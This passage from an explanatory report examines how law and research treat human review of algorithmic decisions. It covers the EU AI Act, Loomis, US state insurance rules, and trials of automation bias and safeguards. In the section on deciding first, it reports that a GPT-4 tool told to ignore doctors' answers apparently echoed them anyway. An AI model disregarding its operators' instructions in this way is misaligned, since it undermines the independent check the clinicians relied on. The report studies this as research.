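The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, goes further in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Where staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the EDPS wants a "presumption of automation by default", meaning that the organisation should treat the tool as if it acted alone and arrange oversight accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final choice between custody and rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool.

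The EDPS paper does not interpret the law or claim that every such tool legally makes decisions. As a working rule, though, its presumption has an advantage over the SCHUFA test because an organisation would have to plan for deference in advance, rather than wait for someone who had been harmed to prove it. The organisation would still need a way to tell whether reliance was heavy.

### The AI Act and automation bias

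The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many tools for policing, credit and public services. Whether a tool decides or advises matters less under the Act.

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, especially if it gives recommendations to human decision-makers. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 mentions no others, not even algorithm aversion.

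Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them adequately. They must also tell people when one of the listed high-risk systems makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty to inform applies even if a person has genuinely made the decision, so it could help a family that Article 22 would not protect.

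Laux and Ruschemeier object that the explicit duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, which is the wrong party or at least not the only right one. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload and the training. A software company could not have given Polish clerks more time or made them less afraid of their supervisors. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read as requiring deployers to address automation bias too. That reading is plausible, but it is not stated in the text.

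They also fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a warning. They argue that Article 14 requires more than that, because oversight must be effective. But a provider that tries too hard could make staff doubt good advice, and the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences of those errors.

Proving a breach would be difficult. One wrong decision cannot show that a reviewer was biased. An expert would need to examine many decisions and, ideally, know the right answer to each, but a dispute about fairness may have no right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that time stamps could reveal reviewers who barely looked at their cases. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the Dutch and Australian benefits scandals took years to come to light, and logs kept only for the minimum period would have been gone by then.

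Providers can also declare that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias could make such a system more influential than its provider intended. Providers have less room to exempt risk scores this way, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

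Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| System | Duties under Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as law enforcement and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
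| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The examples in the first two rows come from the National Law Review. Older systems are otherwise exempt from the duties unless their designs change significantly after the relevant date. A benefits agency that starts using a tool in 2027 could therefore have until 2030 to comply, while a private insurer with a tool of the same age might never have to. The same regulation weakened a general duty on AI training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

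An agency that complies with the AI Act could still be making automated decisions under Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier note that this could happen if its reviewers rely decisively on the score, even if the agency has trained them, warned them about automation bias and given them authority to disagree.

### Loomis and the warnings to judges

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. In the best-known case on risk scores, *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed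 by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the decision. The US Supreme Court declined in 2017 to hear the case.

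The Wisconsin court did limit how judges may use such scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score can't be the determining factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company does not disclose how it calculates the scores;
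- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- its developers had designed it to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

A judge learns from these warnings that the score may be wrong, but not how often or in which direction. The last warning is probably the most useful, because it gives the judge a specific reason to doubt that the score applies to the question at hand.

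In *Loomis* and *SCHUFA*, the courts both considered whether a score was decisive, but they looked at different evidence. The European court relied on a pattern across many loan applications, while the Wisconsin court relied on one judge's account of one sentence, including his later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. An appeal court had no independent way to check that statement. A judge who was strongly influenced by a score could satisfy the Wisconsin rule by listing other reasons. A concurring opinion allowed judges to consider a score but not to rely on it, though even honest judges may be unable to tell which they have done.

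### Laws that reserve coverage denials for clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates how health insurers use software and human reviewers to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software must take account of the individual patient rather than rely only on data about groups, and state regulators can inspect it.

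This rule requires more than a doctor's signature. Doctors who rejected claims in batches, as the complaint against Cigna alleges, could not have considered each patient's history. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator would have to infer from the records that a quick review did not count as a review. It is also unclear how the law would treat a tool that only helps staff decide when to review a patient's stay and leaves every denial to a doctor.

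Other states set different rules. Nebraska prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an AI algorithm as the "sole basis" for denying care as medically unnecessary, so an insurer might comply even if a doctor adds very little. Texas prohibits reviewers there from using an automated system to make such a denial, even "partly". In Arizona, a medical director must review each denial personally and use independent medical judgement.

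State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law generally keeps states from regulating employers' self-funded health plans, and it overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage, the programme at issue in the Lokken case. But federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a suitable health professional review denials based on medical necessity.

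### When a doctor follows or rejects a tool

A patient who sues an American doctor for malpractice must normally show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances. Few courts have applied it to AI advice, but how it would apply is fairly clear while such tools are new. In 2019 the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through the possible cases.

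Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 100 milligrams, and a patient is harmed by the dose a doctor chooses.

| Tool recommends | Doctor gives | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 mg | 100 mg | No |
| 100 mg | 300 mg | Yes |
| 300 mg | 100 mg | No, even if the tool was right |
| 300 mg | 300 mg | Yes, even though the doctor followed the tool |

A doctor's liability depends on the dose they gave, not on whether they agreed with the tool. This encourages doctors to follow advice that confirms ordinary practice and ignore advice that departs from it. That protects patients from the tool's strange errors but may deny them better treatment when the tool's advice improves on ordinary practice. Juries may not apply this rule closely, since mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had contradicted a correct AI.

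The standard of care can also change, so if most radiologists come to use a tool, failing to use it could become negligent. Courts occasionally find that a whole profession's custom is too lax, as Washington's Supreme Court did in 1974 when it held eye doctors negligent for not giving a simple glaucoma test to a patient under 40. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, approved a malpractice standard based on what similar professionals regard as competent rather than on what they customarily do. That could make it easier to defend a doctor who departs from custom to follow a well-tested tool.

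### Why it is hard to sue the developer

A patient harmed by bad software advice might prefer to sue the company that made the software. American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often treated software as a service or as information, although some have recently allowed claims about defective software design. A patient who brings such a claim must usually identify a defect and show that a safer design was possible, which is difficult without access to the model and its test results.

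The doctor's role also makes it harder to hold a software company liable. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or medical device generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, not the patient. A software company may be able to use the same defence. It can also argue that the doctor's independent judgement, rather than the software's recommendation, caused the harm. Contracts between software companies and hospitals may shift the cost of claims to the hospital.

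Under a 2016 federal law, some decision support software isn't regulated as a medical device if health care professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on them. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. It depends on what the developer intends and what doctors are able to do, so it can apply even if a hurried doctor never looks at the explanation.

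A 2024 EU directive will make claims against developers easier. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help a family whose benefits an agency had wrongly stopped.

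## Which safeguards make human review effective?

Laws that require human review assume that reviewers can catch a tool's mistakes. Green argues that people can't do this reliably, and that requiring them to try causes harm of its own. Twenty of the 41 policies in his survey restrict decisions that software makes alone, and an agency can satisfy most of these by having someone approve the software's decisions without examining them. Others call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means reviewers can override the tool, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green responds that people often judge poorly when to override, that explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists despite training and instructions to check.

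Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. In Green's view, judging a prediction is harder than making one, but this is true of only some errors. Review should work best against errors that the reviewer can find by checking available records. A hotline worker can open a family's file and see six earlier reports that the score left out, but she can hardly tell whether a score of 14 should have been 12.

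Green also thinks that a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt bad tools and to blame junior staff when those tools fail. His example is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would instead require the agency to justify the tool in a written report before using it. The agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable at all, since some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, may be unjust however accurate the tool is. The tool's role would then depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, public tests.

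| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm would share the work, the agency would have to test them together, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. It could adopt the tool only if the tests suggested that decisions improve and that reviewers can do what the plan requires. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it. Green found no policy that required such tests.

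His proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the tool, but nobody has shown that it leads to better choices. Laboratory tests may also be poor predictors of what happens in an office. Kentucky's bail recommendation changed decisions at first and then lost much of its effect, which a test lasting a few weeks would have missed. A small randomised pilot, like the ones in Colorado child protection, would provide better evidence than a laboratory study, and agencies could run one before deciding whether to adopt a tool fully.

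### What reviewers can add

Reviewers sometimes protect people from a tool's flaws, as Allegheny's staff did when faulty scores hid families' histories. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also protect people from arbitrary differences between models, in a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10 for the applicant's chance of admission. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and chose at random which model's score the officers saw.

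Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The choice of model apparently had little effect on admission, but the data are compatible with an increase of up to 1.1 points. Because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, an increase that large would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

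The officers may also have ignored the scores. Lee and colleagues treat the scores as influential because applicants with higher scores were admitted more often. But both models predicted admission from the application itself, so that pattern would appear even if nobody had looked at a score. The experiment had no group of applications without scores, so it can't distinguish officers who filtered out the noise from officers who ignored the scores altogether.

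Evidence from Europe is less encouraging. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased, according to the conference abstract. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

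This supports Green, because correcting the tool did more than adding a reviewer. But it doesn't show that the professionals were careless. Discrimination is a pattern across many applications, and a reviewer who sees one at a time may have no way to notice it, so someone has to examine the results across all applications.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Reviewers who record their own judgement before seeing the tool's output can't anchor that judgement on it or avoid thinking through the case. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this order with 70 American doctors, who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some consulted the AI from the start. Others answered first, then pasted their answers into the AI, saw its analysis and could revise. In both groups, the AI could also compare the doctor's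 reasoning with its own.

| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Overall scores did not differ significantly between doctors who saw the AI's analysis first and those who answered first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026). This is expected when the AI is better than the doctors, because anchoring on good advice improves the answer. Among doctors who answered first, the AI's analysis improved the score for diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how well answering first protects doctors from bad advice.

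Having doctors answer first also affected the AI's output. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the cases where the doctor had answered first, and in 3% of the others. The researchers had instructed the AI to ignore the doctor's answers, but apparently it didn't always do so. A second opinion that repeats the first is a poor check on it, so the AI should produce its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

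Other tests of making people answer before seeing advice, and of similar ways to make them think before accepting it, have had mixed results. Such designs worked in *To Trust or to Think*, the experiment on ingredient substitutions described earlier, and Raees and Papangelis list them among the interventions with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, suggests, based on earlier experiments, that people in a hurry may balance speed and accuracy better if they see the advice first.

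Even if answering first doesn't improve decisions, it gives the office the record of unaided judgement that it needs to measure reliance.

### Accuracy reminders and warning lights

Reviewers can't check every output thoroughly, so a tool could show them which outputs need the most attention. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a trial with 72 doctors. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

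According to the trial's registration, three language models, including GPT-5.1 itself, rated their confidence in each recommendation. The signal was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). All the doctors had at least ten hours of prior training on language models, so this gain came on top of any benefit from training.

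It isn't clear whether the reminder or the light helped, because the same doctors saw both. The larger uncertainty is whether the light would work on a model's own mistakes. Other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has written into an answer, but miss one that a model with similar training made on its own.

Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. A good light flags 8 of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones. Doctors then have 26 cases to examine closely, and only 2 of the 74 green cases are wrong. If the rating models tend to miss the same problems as the tool and flag only 3 of its errors, 7 wrong answers get a green light. Doctors may find those errors harder to catch than they would with no light, because a second system has rated the answers as reliable.

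The wording of a reminder may matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants in a simulated medical task the system's error rate, framed as either its accuracy or its risk of error. Emphasising the risk protected people more from the AI's bias. Organisations could apply this at no cost by telling staff that a tool is wrong in 10% of cases rather than right in 90%.

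### Showing more than one answer

A tool can also express uncertainty by showing several possible courses of action. The admissions experiment did not include this; officers saw one score and no sign that another model disagreed.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared a single recommended treatment with displays of options to consider or to avoid. Several doctors found multiple options confusing, and one called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Many in the group shown options to avoid said they would rather know what to do. Seven participants wrote that the AI's advice encouraged them to think, and one spent longer on the patient because it felt as if someone was judging the decision.

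These comments describe how the displays felt, and people may dislike a display that makes them more accurate. But they do suggest that doctors who have to work out why the software offers three treatments have less attention left for the patient. A plain recommendation that sometimes conflicts with the doctor's own view may prompt a second look with less effort.

### Explanations that people can check

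Designers often add explanations so that reviewers can spot faulty reasoning, but explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Wrong recommendations with simple explanations made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate. Green cites research in which explanations increased trust even though they had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

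Five studies cited in *AI Watchdog*, with 731 participants in total, help explain the mixed record. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone, so they are useful if they give the reviewer something quick to verify.

In the Allegheny fault, for example, a screen showing "low risk, based on the family's history" would have seemed reasonable and given the worker nothing to check. If it had shown "earlier reports found: 0", a worker who could see six reports in the file would have known at once that something was wrong. Showing the inputs would not reveal some errors, such as a formula that gave too much weight to a correct entry.

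### What training can do

Training has had modest results. Teaching Skitka's student participants about typical errors helped them reject wrong instructions but not notice when alerts were missing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that doctors remained vulnerable to automation bias after 20 hours of instruction.

Practice on realistic mistakes may work better than general warnings. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a clinical review, proposes simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and a pause whenever the advice conflicts with what doctors see at the bedside. A trial would need to compare trained and untrained staff months after the training. It would also need to count how often each group rejected correct advice, because training that made people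 suspicious of all advice would also help them catch errors.

### Changing how the office works

Staff who notice an error still need to be able to act on it. Meaningful human review is review by a person with the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome. The EDPS draws on a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, who add that reviewers must want to do the job properly. The EDPS also reports two problems that a better interface would not solve. Some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or even prohibited overrides, and the professionals in Gaudeul's experiment tended to put their company's interests above fairness.

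An employer's assurance that staff check the output is weak evidence that the review is effective. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reports that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs and 67% say they do so significantly. Those figures don't show how many errors the checks catch. The organisational remedies below could help show this, but most are proposals, and there is little evidence on whether they improve decisions in everyday work.

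An office could ask staff for reasons when they agree with a tool as well as when they override it. In the earlier model of blame, a worker who had to do paperwork only for overrides followed the tool unless she was 79% sure it was wrong. If agreement required the same paperwork, that threshold would fall back to 71%. But staff who had to justify every case would probably paste in stock phrases. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of all cases would keep the burden equal with a tenth of the writing. If the office asked about every override but only a tenth of agreements, the threshold would fall only to 78%.

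A manager could also audit a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the tool, by having a second person decide them without seeing its output. The sample should cover favourable and unfavourable outcomes separately. The ICO points out that a hiring manager may consider a successful candidate's application carefully but reject a low-scoring one with a click. An audit that looked mainly at the people hired would make the review seem more careful than it was.

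Small audits can also be falsely reassuring. If an audit finds no errors in 60 cases where the reviewer agreed with the tool, the true error rate in such cases could still be about 5%. To find out how many errors the tool's influence causes, the office could withhold the output in a small random share of cases, as researchers did in Dane County and Colorado.

An office can directly measure how often staff catch errors by planting known ones, as experimenters do. It should use closed or invented cases so that a false score doesn't harm a real family. If staff catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The test also needs correct outputs, because a worker who rejects everything catches every error. Staff who know that errors are coming may look harder than usual, so the test may overstate how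 many errors they usually catch.

These safeguards all depend on a log of what the tool showed at the time. The log should include the score, the software version, the data it used, when the worker opened the file, and any judgement the worker recorded first. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the Allegheny fault because they could compare the scores shown on the screen with the correct ones. A log helps investigators see whether a worker ignored the evidence or never received it, though it does not prevent mistakes.

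### What the extra time costs

The EDPS says organisations should give reviewers enough time for the amount of judgement each decision needs. If an office handles 1,000 cases a month, spending ten more minutes on each adds about 167 hours of work, which is more than one full-time job at 140 hours a month.

| Measure in an office with 1,000 cases a month | Extra hours a month |
| --- | --- |
| Ten more minutes on every case | 167 |
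| Ten more minutes on the quarter of cases most in doubt | 42 |
| Answering before seeing the output, at 92 more seconds a case | 26 |
| Second review of 60 agreements, at 20 minutes each | 20 |

Everett and colleagues found the 92-second difference between the two orders after excluding doctors who had not followed the instructions. With all doctors included, the difference was 57 seconds and not statistically significant. A hotline or a benefits office could need more or less time.

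Whether 167 hours is too much depends on how many more errors staff catch and how much harm those errors would have done. If the tool is wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases and the extra time raises the number of errors staff catch from 50 to 60, each additional error caught takes nearly 17 hours of work. That time is easier to justify if the error would have cost a family its income than if somebody would have corrected it the next day. If an agency bought the tool to save staff time, proper review may use up much of the saving.

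### When more overrides help

Most of these safeguards are meant to make people more willing to disagree with a tool, but disagreement reduces errors only if the overrides are better than the outputs they replace. In a yes-or-no decision, a correct override removes one error and an incorrect override adds one, so more than half of the overrides must be correct for total errors to fall. In the following hypothetical example, the tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases.

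| | Before the safeguard | After the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides | 50 | 150 |
| Right overrides | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong overrides | 20 | 90 |
| Share of the tool's errors caught | 30% | 60% |
| Errors in the final decisions | 90 | 130 |

The safeguard has doubled the catch rate but made decisions worse, because only 30 of the 100 additional overrides were right. An office that measured only how many planted errors reviewers caught would conclude that the safeguard had worked.

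The answer can change if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a hotline counts a missed case of serious harm as four times as bad as a needless visit. Changing "close" to "investigate" is then worthwhile if more than one in five such overrides is right, while changing "investigate" to "close" is worthwhile only if more than four in five are right. The additional overrides in the example would therefore be an improvement if they all changed "close" to "investigate". Spain's rule that police officers may raise a woman's risk level but not lower it makes some sense for this reason, although each needless increase takes protection away from someone else.

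An agency has to estimate how often overrides in each direction are right before it encourages more of them. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so a safeguard that only made them override it more often would probably have done harm.
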